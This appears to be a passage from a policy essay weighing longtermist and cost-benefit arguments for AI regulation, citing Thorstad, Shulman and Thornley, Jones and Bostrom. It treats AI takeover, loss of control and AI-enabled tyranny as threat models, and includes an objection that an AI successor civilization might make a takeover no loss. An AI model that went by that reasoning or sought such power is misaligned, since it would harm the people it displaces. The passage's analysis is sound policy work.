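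The first part, which covers the dangerous centuries, is never more than *v*, but the second, which covers the safe ones, can be very large. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. The safe future is then worth 999 centuries, and halving this century's risk adds 0.1 × 999 plus 0.1, or 100 centuries, which is 200 times the gain when the risk never falls. The table gives the gain from the same law, in centuries of value, for other lengths of the dangerous period and other levels of later risk.

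| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| 5 | 4 | 41 | 410 |
| 10 | 2 | 14 | 135 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 2 | 15 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of one weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die whatever he does and would do better to enjoy the time he has.

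Sagan thought humanity was not wise enough for the power it had gained, and Ord hopes it will grow more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad finds this too vague to support the claim that risk will fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. He takes unity as an example. A country with 5% of the world's population that cares only about its own citizens has too little reason to prevent extinction. Joining a world government would give it a reason to protect twenty times as many people, a real improvement but well short of what the hypothesis needs.

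In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on economic grounds that existential risk could fall as societies grow richer. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption does less for them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, rising as a country industrializes and falling once it is rich. Aschenbrenner proved that in a model of economic growth, under certain conditions, the best division of resources drives existential risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available but has two doubts. First, the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry most people, from AI and engineered pathogens, come from technology. Safety research also needs new technology, which can itself be dangerous. Research on deflecting asteroids, for example, might also let someone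 steer one towards Earth. Second, the proof assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay. Anyone who supports AI regulation because markets and governments neglect safety should share this second doubt, since the far-future benefits of regulation depend on later generations not neglecting safety.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with a total existential risk of 1 in 6. A colony on Mars would be little help against a hostile superintelligence. Settlements many light years apart might be safe from one another, but humanity probably won't build them for millennia.

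The remaining argument is that safe advanced AI would end the dangerous period. In *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell imagines a benevolent AI system that watches for threats everywhere and stops them far more effectively than today's police, under strong liberal protections against abuse. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad sets this argument aside because it raises too many separate questions about AI. Chappell quotes him elsewhere as finding the idea "gag-inducingly counterintuitive".

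Avoiding an AI catastrophe would secure the far future only if other risks also fell. Ord's estimates put the existential risk this century at 10% from AI and about 7% from other sources. If AI risk disappeared after this century but the other risks stayed at that level, humanity could expect to survive only about 12 more centuries. AI would also have to protect people against pathogens, nuclear war and whatever weapons come later. A system able to do that would need enormous power, and the wrong people could use it to impose a permanent tyranny, which is also an existential risk. This argument is therefore a reason to regulate how companies and governments build advanced AI and who controls it, but also a reason not to ban it permanently. It also assumes that AI will be transformative, which is disputed.

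### How probable a safer future has to be

Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in a 2022 paper, but says in the later version only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) thinks neither conclusion would settle how valuable it is to lower risk today, because an improbable hypothesis can still account for most of the expected value. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century. Halving this century's risk then adds 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 10.5 expected centuries, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% case.

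Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. To produce astronomical values, the hypothesis must claim that the risk is now 10% to 20% a century, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years or longer. He sees no reason to give this combination a probability as high as 1%. He argues that anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as one in which everybody in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. Most such scenarios must have tiny probabilities, since they exclude one another.

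Chappell replied in the comments that people reasonably start from different views about what is plausible. It seems to him just as bold to be nearly certain that humanity will never become safe, and he objects to requiring arguments from only one side. This reply is fair, but it gives a legislature no evidence for choosing between the two philosophers' confident views.

Past levels of risk are some evidence about whether high risk will last. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out that risk must have been low for most of human history, or we would not be here. If it is high now, it rose recently, and it is not obvious why the rise should be permanent. Another commenter answers that a steady trend, slow oscillations or rare sudden jumps would all make continued high risk more likely than a quick return to safety, and that technology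 matters more than abstract patterns. The exchange makes it hard to defend a probability of 1 in a billion for the time of perils, but it does not establish a probability of 10%.

The risk might also fall gradually. Toby Crisford, commenting on Chappell's essay, argued that a very long future requires implausibly small risks, then withdrew the objection. If the risk in the *N*th century is 1 in *N*, so that it is 2% in the 50th century and 0.1% in the 1,000th, the chance of surviving all *N* centuries is also 1 in *N*. The expected number of centuries is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, but so slowly that it reaches only about 17 if civilization can last at most a billion years. If risk falls this gradually, the future is astronomically valuable only if later centuries are also worth much more than this one. If the *N*th century is worth *N* times as much as the present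 one, the same billion years have an expected value of 10 million present centuries.

### Effects that fade or that nobody can foresee

Even if the future is long, a law passed now may stop making a difference to it. Christian Tarsney calls this the epistemic challenge to longtermism. Most effects of a policy fade or become impossible to predict within decades. Preventing extinction seems to be an exception, because extinction is permanent. But the benefit lasts only until some later event destroys civilization anyway, so Tarsney's model includes a constant rate at which such events cancel the difference people make today.

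Unlike Thorstad's basic model, Tarsney's analysis allows for uncertainty about that rate, and the uncertainty helps the longtermist. Two estimates in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, illustrate this. The Stern Review on climate change allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which implies an average of 1,000 further years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high, and a tenth of it, 0.01%, implies 10,000 years. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%. Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well if we maximize expected value, but that on some reasonable views about the world this result depends on very small probabilities of vast benefits.

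We may not even know whether a law makes the future better or worse. Hilary Greaves distinguishes two forms of this cluelessness. In the first, an act could have large effects, but we have no reason to think good ones more likely than bad ones. Leaving home a minute late may change which children are conceived, and one of them might become a dictator or a great scientist, but we can ignore both possibilities because neither seems more likely. In the second, which applies to many policies, we have specific reasons on each side and no good way to weigh them. A licensing law for AI could give researchers time to make systems safer, but it could also push development towards less careful companies or countries, or leave a few licensed firms with dangerous amounts of power.

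Some philosophers think that in such cases one should not settle on a single probability. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a commentary on a paper by Adam Elga, repeats his example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If someone asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, it is natural to give a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga rejects ranges, but Andreas Mogensen argues that if longtermists use them to estimate far-future effects, they may be unable to say even that a gift to a highly effective charity does more good than a gift to an ordinary one.

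Suppose the licensing law could have any effect from lowering existential risk by 0.2 percentage points to raising it by 0.1, and that survival is worth 10,000 centuries. The law's effect then ranges from a gain of 20 centuries to a loss of 10. If the law is also certain to save 1,000 people from cyberattacks on hospitals, that barely moves either end of the range, and the law is still neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

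Chappell thinks this goes too far. He argues that we can reasonably expect good government to be better for the long run than nuclear war, just as we can expect a new paperclip factory to raise the number of paperclips. He adds that if we give some weight to views on which we are clueless and some to views on which sensible policies tend to help, only the second kind affect our decision. Anthony DiGiovanni objects that this works only for people who already have precise probabilities, and that choosing one precise number means favouring some views over others without a reason. Chappell's argument is convincing for nuclear war, since hardly anyone can name a serious long-term benefit of it, but less so for AI licensing, since informed people take seriously some specific arguments that licensing could backfire. His argument applies better to incident reports and whistleblower protection, because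 it is harder to see how they would make a catastrophe more likely.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Chappell's argument for taking small chances seriously leads to an uncomfortable position that philosophers call fanaticism, the view that for any certain benefit, some tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Thorstad quotes, gives a 0.01% chance to Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10^52 happy people. The expected number is then 10^48, so lowering existential risk by 1 in 10^20 is worth 10^28 lives. By this reasoning, a government should let a million people die to obtain that reduction.

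Rejecting fanaticism also has consequences that are hard to accept, as Hayden Wilkinson, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown. Suppose that a measure is certain to save one life, and that we could multiply the number of lives by ten by accepting a 1% lower chance of success. This seems a good trade, and so does each further trade on the same terms. After 2,000 such trades the measure would save 10^2,000 lives, but its chance of success would be about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who prefers to save the original life must either refuse one of the trades or accept that a series of improvements can lead to something worse. Refusing means that at some point no benefit, however large, can make up for a slightly smaller chance of getting it. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to accept that what they should do now depends on facts about distant places and past ages that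 their choices cannot affect.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad lists proposed thresholds of about 1 in 100,000 (Condorcet), 1 in a million (the mathematician Émile Borel) and 5 in 10^16 (the philosopher Bradley Monton). Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any sensible threshold would affect their case. They argue that wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries a 1 in a million risk of death, is not fanatical, and in their AI example, spending $1 billion lowers existential risk by 1 in 100,000.

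Thorstad answers that the vast benefit also depends on the time of perils being real and several disputed philosophical claims being true. If the time of perils has a 1% probability and there is a 1% chance that the philosophical claims are all true, the chance of the benefit falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. That is below Borel's threshold, though still far above Monton's. A national law or treaty could change the risk by much more than a single grant could. If it cut extinction risk by one percentage point, the chance of the benefit would be 1 in a million under the same two assumptions. The chance that such a law saves the people now alive doesn't depend on the time of perils.

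### AI successors and a future without AI

A different objection is that the future may be long and valuable, but human extinction would not necessarily end it. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization behind, whereas an AI system that took over might build one, which could spread through the galaxy and contain huge numbers of conscious minds. Utilitarians who count all welfare equally should not mind whether those minds are biological. On this view, extinction by AI is terrible for the people it kills, but it is more like one generation replacing another than like losing all future value, and anyone who thinks otherwise is giving special weight to the human species.

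Defenders of the usual longtermist view reply that AI systems may not be conscious, that they might care about things with no value, or that an AI civilization might contain much suffering. Critics respond that human civilization might turn out badly too, that many longtermists accept theories of mind on which AI could be conscious, and that with so little evidence we should not assume that either future is better.

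The strength of the longtermist case for preventing an AI takeover depends on how valuable the AI civilization would be relative to a human one. If it would be worth half as much, a takeover would lose half the value of the future, and the case for preventing it would only be halved. To reduce the loss a thousandfold, the AI civilization would have to be worth 99.9% as much as ours, and nobody can claim to know its value that precisely. But if it might equally well be worth more than ours, a takeover could be a gain from this point of view, and we are again clueless about whether preventing it would improve the far future. This doesn't affect people who think humanity owes it to earlier generations to carry on their work, because they value human survival for reasons other than total welfare.

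The objection also applies only to some AI risks. If terrorists used a model to design a pathogen that killed everyone, no AI civilization would follow unless the machines could already maintain themselves. So the objection weakens the longtermist case for rules to prevent loss of control, but it barely weakens the case for rules to prevent AI from helping people make biological weapons.

Longtermists also have a reason to fear that nobody will ever develop advanced AI. Without it, humanity might live on Earth for another 100,000 years at roughly today's standard of living until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed everyone. If settling the galaxy was possible, that future would realize perhaps a billionth of humanity's potential. For someone who judges outcomes by total welfare, this is nearly as great a loss as extinction next year. It would count as an existential catastrophe by Ord's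 definition, even though most people living through it might notice nothing wrong.

A pause on AI therefore creates an existential risk if it might become permanent. If a pause lowered the chance of extinction by two percentage points but created a 3% chance that humanity gives up advanced AI forever, it would do more harm than good. By Bostrom's figures, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, so even a temporary pause of a thousand years would be a small loss for the far future, though not for living people who need new medicines. The argument thus favours pauses that end automatically unless a legislature renews them, and it gives almost no reason to oppose audits or disclosure.

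### What remains of the longtermist case

In their AI example, Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion lowers existential risk by 1 in 100,000 and that a century contains 10 billion lives. The table uses Thorstad's model to recalculate the expected lives saved per $100 under several assumptions about later risk. For comparison, $100 spent on bednets saves an expected 0.025 lives.

| Existential risk per century | Lives saved per $100 | Compared with bednets |
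|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 0.05 | 2 times |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 1.4 | 55 times |
| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 10 | 400 times |
| 20% this century, then 0.01% | 100 | 4,000 times |
| 99% chance of the first row, 1% chance of the fourth | 1 | 42 times |

If the risk never falls, AI safety is still a good use of money, at $2,000 per life saved, provided the 1 in 100,000 figure is right. But in that case, counting all future people makes the benefit only about six times as large as counting only people alive today. If an AI law isn't worthwhile for a country's current citizens, the added benefit to their descendants would rarely justify it. A long, costly pause would need strong evidence that it would greatly reduce the risk.

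If the danger from AI will soon pass, the far future dominates the cost-benefit calculation, and even expensive rules are worthwhile for a modest cut in risk. The strongest reason to expect the danger to pass is that safe AI would protect humanity afterwards. This argument therefore supports licensing and temporary pauses but not a permanent ban, which would prevent safe AI from being built. Even if there is only a 1% chance that the danger will pass, the argument still holds for people who maximize expected value. People who ignore small probabilities will want to know how much the law itself changes the risk.

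Someone who is clueless about the far future can't use any of the figures in the table, and has no basis for concluding that regulation would make the far future better or worse. A strict consequentialist in this position may be unable to say whether the law is better overall, but a legislature has a more ordinary duty to the people it governs and can decide based on what the law would do for them.

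## Costs and benefits for people alive today

A law to prevent AI catastrophes can be worth its cost even if we count only people alive today. Such a catastrophe would kill people who are alive now, and governments already pay to reduce far smaller risks to them, such as those from traffic and air pollution. Cost-benefit analysis, which governments use for these decisions, strongly supports spending on AI safety. It is less conclusive about slowing AI down, because a delay also has downsides for the same people.

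### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the monetary value that governments put on preventing one expected death. It doesn't measure what any particular person is worth. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the value of a statistical life in this example is $10 million.

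Economists estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death by surveying them, or by looking at what they spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley report that American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European agencies mainly on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main value for preventing one death in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and two other federal agencies used about $12 million.

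These figures are based on very small risks and become less reliable for large ones. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, which is more than most people own. The figures are more reliable for measures that change each person's risk by a fraction of a percentage point, as most AI proposals would.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since their threshold of 5 billion deaths is at least 5/9 of humanity, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. (How far anyone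 can trust such estimates is a separate question.)

They then propose a programme of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value of that cut follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
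3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, this comes to $646 billion.

The programme's benefits exceed its costs by almost $250 billion, even under deliberately unfavourable assumptions. These include the lowest official value of a life and the highest official discount rate, with all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion. With the inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

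The value of a life and the discount rate are already at the unfavourable end of their official ranges, so disputing either is unlikely to overturn the result. It depends much more on the 0.1-point cut in risk. If the true cut were 0.05 points, the benefit would be $323 billion and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point figure by asking the reader to imagine a very large number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This is plausible if the total risk is 1.85%, because the programme would have to remove only about a twentieth of it. If the total risk were ten times smaller, removing a twentieth of it would be worth only $65 billion.

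At most $10 billion of the programme's $319.6 billion is for AI, compared with about $300 billion for biological risks and up to $10 billion for nuclear risks. The biological measures can be justified without estimates of unprecedented disasters, because Covid-19 shows how much a pandemic can cost, but there is no comparable record of harm from AI. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures cost.

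The AI money would pay for research into making systems do what their developers intend, understanding how they work, and policy. On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion would be justified if this work lowered the decade's risk by only about 1 in 65,000. That is a strong argument for funding the research, but it has little bearing on licences or a pause, whose main costs do not appear in a government's budget. Shulman and Thornley mention that very cautious regulation could deprive people of new products and cures, but they raise this as an objection to policies that give the far future overwhelming weight, and their calculation leaves it out.

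### How much to spend on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers the risk from AI alone. He starts from the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the risk lies within the next 20 years and money could remove all of it, this would justify spending at least 5% of GDP a year.

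But money may remove only part of the risk. In Jones's model, the risk of extinction after spending *x* is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α describes how effective the spending is. His main case has a single 1% risk at the end of ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, with no weight on future generations. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks anywhere between 0% and 2%. On average the best amount was 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

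These results, from the March 2025 version, are inconsistent with the paper's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. In the main case, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million per life is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the benefit but only one year when calculating the cost. If it counted the cost of all ten years, even the first dollar in the main case would buy less than 50 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero. But if the risk were 5%, the lower of the two median estimates that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the first dollars would pay for themselves.

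Jones values a life about as highly as Shulman and Thornley do, so they disagree mainly about how much spending reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.4% of one year's American GDP. In Jones's main case, that sum would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley assume. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in effectiveness, since some of Shulman and Thornley's measures target pandemics, against which vaccines and protective equipment are known to help. For AI, the case for a very large budget depends on evidence that research or regulation lowers the risk, but a budget of a few billion dollars can be justified even if one is quite pessimistic about this.

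### What people would risk for growth

The 2025 paper assumes that companies will build advanced AI. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked whether they should. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone, and worked out how large a risk people would accept. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and that people should accept much larger risks if AI also lowers death rates.

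A simplified calculation shows why. Take an American with 40 years left to live, whose remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption, as in Jones's 2025 paper. Each year of life is worth 4.5 times that year's consumption. Suppose AI would either kill everyone immediately or make everyone ten times richer. The table shows the highest risk of death this person should accept. The parameter θ describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If θ is 2, the first doubling adds as much as all later increases together, and if θ is 3, it adds three times as much as they do.

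| θ | Ten times richer | Ten times richer, but twice as rich without AI anyway | Ten times richer and twice as long to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 24% | 67% |
| 2 | 17% | 7% | 58% |
| 3 | 10% | 2% | 55% |

When θ is 2 or more, people soon get most of the benefit that money can bring. Even unlimited wealth adds less than a quarter to the value of a life, while doubling the length of a life doubles its value. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a 2024 extension of Jones's paper, adds growth that would happen without advanced AI. It finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people who would get richer anyway have less to gain from taking them. The middle column illustrates this effect.

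Someone who expects AI to bring mainly cheaper goods and higher incomes should support fairly strict rules, even if the risk of catastrophe is only a few per cent. The case against slowing AI down is much stronger if AI will greatly extend people's lives, but that is the most speculative of the promised benefits.

### Delay when people are already dying

Bostrom treats longer lives as the main benefit. He pointed out in 2003 that people now alive might prefer faster progress if it could save them from ageing, and his new paper uses this idea to model when to launch superintelligence. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die without some radical advance.

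The simplest version compares launching at once with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly death rate of about 0.07%, and anyone who kept that rate for life could expect to live about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years. If superintelligence achieved this but had a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching would increase life expectancy whenever

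(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. And if people discount future years of life at 3%, 1,400 years count for only about 33 and 40 years for about 18, so even with the full 1,400 years the limit falls to about 44%.

Few supporters of regulation want to give up advanced AI forever, however, so the more useful version of the model asks how long to wait. Safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophe each year, but people die in the meantime. In this model it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

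*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀ + ρ),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, *k* the rate at which safety work lowers the risk, and ρ the discount rate. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year and there is no discounting, *p*\* is about 19%. At that point another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of humanity would die during the year who would otherwise have survived the launch.

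The table gives Bostrom's best delays for several starting risks, first without discounting and then at 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None; none | None; none | None; 29 years | 14 years; 76 years |
| 10% | None; none | 8 months; 2.6 years | 9.4 years; 11.3 years | 13.8 years; 15.8 years |
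| 50% | 7 months; 8 months | 2.6 years; 2.6 years | 3.9 years; 3.9 years | 4.6 years; 4.6 years |

Discounting lengthens many of the delays because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life people are waiting for. The delay is short when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The delays get shorter if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now.

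These delays are probably too short, because the model overstates how many people die at first. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of humanity. The model's figure is 2.5%, because it assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying every year, whereas for most people the chance is low now and rises as they age. If the rate instead averages 1% over the next decade, which allows for some ageing, then with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% of its level each year, *p*\* is about 8% instead of 19%, and the best delay without discounting rises from eight months to more than eight years. Bostrom's qualitative point still holds, because people die during any delay, but his numbers support haste much less than they seem to.

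In a later version of the model, the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can test the finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year for the next five. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. In many scenarios, finishing the system sooner would also help. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before releasing it. This is an argument against halting development today, but it supports requiring the most capable systems to pass safety tests before release, with the length of the wait depending on the results. Bostrom says that the models do not imply any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm.

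People also differ in how much risk they should accept. If the risk falls by 10% of its level each year and nobody discounts the future, a person with 60 years left to live should want to wait until it reaches about 13%, while a person with 8 years left should accept 54%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. A leader who cares mainly about his own survival could have the same reason to hurry. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that it is rational for selfish actors to accept more risk than is rational for humanity as a whole. That difference is a reason not to leave the launch decision to the people who run AI companies.

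Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly attack the way it measures people's interests. One online commenter objected that the paper's moral assumption settles the answer in advance. If only the length and quality of existing people's lives matter, and only AI can extend those lives greatly, the model will unsurprisingly recommend large gambles. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a sum of life-years leaves these wishes out.

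Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies, as philosophers often do, without claiming that it is the whole truth. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. He also argues in his paper that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because some people would wait for their grandchildren's sake and others would hurry for their grandparents'. Another commenter supported him by citing a survey in which people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

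The critics have the stronger argument on public policy. Cost-benefit analysis measures what people are willing to pay for, whatever their reasons, so a grandmother who would give up a chance of a longer life to make her grandchildren safer counts as someone who prefers to wait. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that governments should fund refuges to help civilization recover if citizens are willing to pay for them. Some people who care about their own survival also reject Bostrom's conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

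### What federal agencies have to count

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget publishes Circular A-4, which tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations. On his first day as president, in January 2021, Joe Biden asked the office to suggest how regulatory review could promote several values, including "the interests of future generations".

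Some lawyers saw this as a chance to bring in catastrophic risk. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, observed that no public assessment of a federal regulation had tried to calculate the value of regulating hostile or misaligned AI. He proposed amending the circular so that agencies would quantify the costs and benefits of such rules, and add a written justification when the result depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. He also wanted agencies to report regularly on the catastrophic risks in their fields, because the circular only covers how to assess rules that have already been proposed.

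The office issued a revised circular in November 2023. It covered catastrophic risks and effects on future generations, and it lowered the standard discount rate to 2%. At that rate, the lives in Shulman and Thornley's calculation would be worth $1.04 trillion instead of $646 billion. On January 31, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the office to revoke the revised circular and reinstate the 2003 version, which used discount rates of 3% and 7%.

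The reversal makes it harder to justify measures whose benefits are many decades away, but it matters less for dangers expected within ten years. Shulman and Thornley's programme passes a cost-benefit test even at a 7% discount rate. The circular applies only to rules that federal agencies write, so neither version bound Congress or the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois.

### The threshold for a costly rule

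Suppose that a rule on advanced AI costs the United States 1% of GDP every year for ten years. With GDP at $85,000 per person, each American pays $850 a year, or $8,500 in all. At $10 million per life, the rule pays for itself if it lowers each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe during the decade by at least

$8,500 / $10,000,000 = 0.085 percentage points,

or about 1 in 1,200. That assumes a catastrophe that would kill everyone and ignores discounting. On Shulman and Thornley's more cautious assumptions, with $7 million per life, a catastrophe that kills five people in nine, and a discount rate of 7% with the benefit at the end of the decade, the risk of catastrophe would have to fall by about 0.3 points. Whether a rule could achieve this depends on how large the risk is to begin with.

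| Risk of an AI catastrophe over the decade | Share the rule must remove | Share on the cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 3% |
| 1% | 9% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 85% | Cannot pay for itself |
| 0.01% | Cannot pay for itself | Cannot pay for itself |

Ord's estimate for AI corresponds to a risk of about 1% per decade. Someone who accepts that estimate should support the rule if it would remove at least about a tenth to a third of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.01% should oppose the rule even if it would eliminate the risk entirely.

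One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, far more than disclosure or audits would plausibly cost. A reporting law that cost developers $100 million a year would have to lower each American's risk of death over the decade by only about 1 in 3 million to justify its cost. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely could still support such a law if they expect it to have some effect.

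A long pause could cost much more than 1% of GDP a year, because losses from slower growth accumulate. If a pause lowered yearly growth from 3% to 2% for ten years, each American would lose about $54,000 over the decade. To justify that loss, the pause would have to lower the risk by more than half a percentage point, and by even more if the economy never caught up.

Delaying AI would also mean losing the lives it might have saved in the meantime. If a one-year delay postponed treatments that would prevent 1% of all deaths, about 620,000 more people would die worldwide, and the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by a further 0.008 percentage points to make up for them. If AI would soon prevent nearly all deaths, as Bostrom imagines, each year of delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points, even if it cost no money. That is less than a tenth of the risk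 for someone who puts it at 10%. But for someone who puts it at 0.5%, a delay of more than about eight months would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the risk entirely.

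## The premise that AI will be transformative

The calculations so far treat an AI catastrophe as an event with some probability per decade or century, and their results don't depend on how fast society is changing. People who expect AI to be transformative think this speed matters. If they are right, AI may change society faster than legislatures can respond, especially once it helps to build better AI. Some results, such as an extreme concentration of power, may also be hard to undo even if nobody dies.

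### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask the reader to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived within ten years. The United States would have dropped the first atomic bomb three months after it started the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

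If technology advanced ten times faster, people would have less time to respond to each development, because they can't deliberate ten times faster. The effect would be the same as if technology kept its usual pace and everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The speedup would change only the dates of events if elections, court cases and human thought sped up equally, but many institutions also have fixed timetables. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

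Legislation is slower still. In Illinois, the yearly audits of AI developers begin about 18 months after the governor signed the act. If technology moved at ten times its usual pace, those 18 months would bring 15 years' worth of change, and the first auditors would be applying a law as outdated as one written in 2011 would be today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human decisions would lag behind fast progress, and that some of those decisions would be hard to reverse. They don't claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress, since it could also bring cures and great wealth. But one of their main worries is that whoever controls the most capable AI could take over a country or the world. Today even a dictator needs enough soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. If AI could do their work, this check on power would be much weaker, and a law passed afterwards might come too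 late to restore it.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

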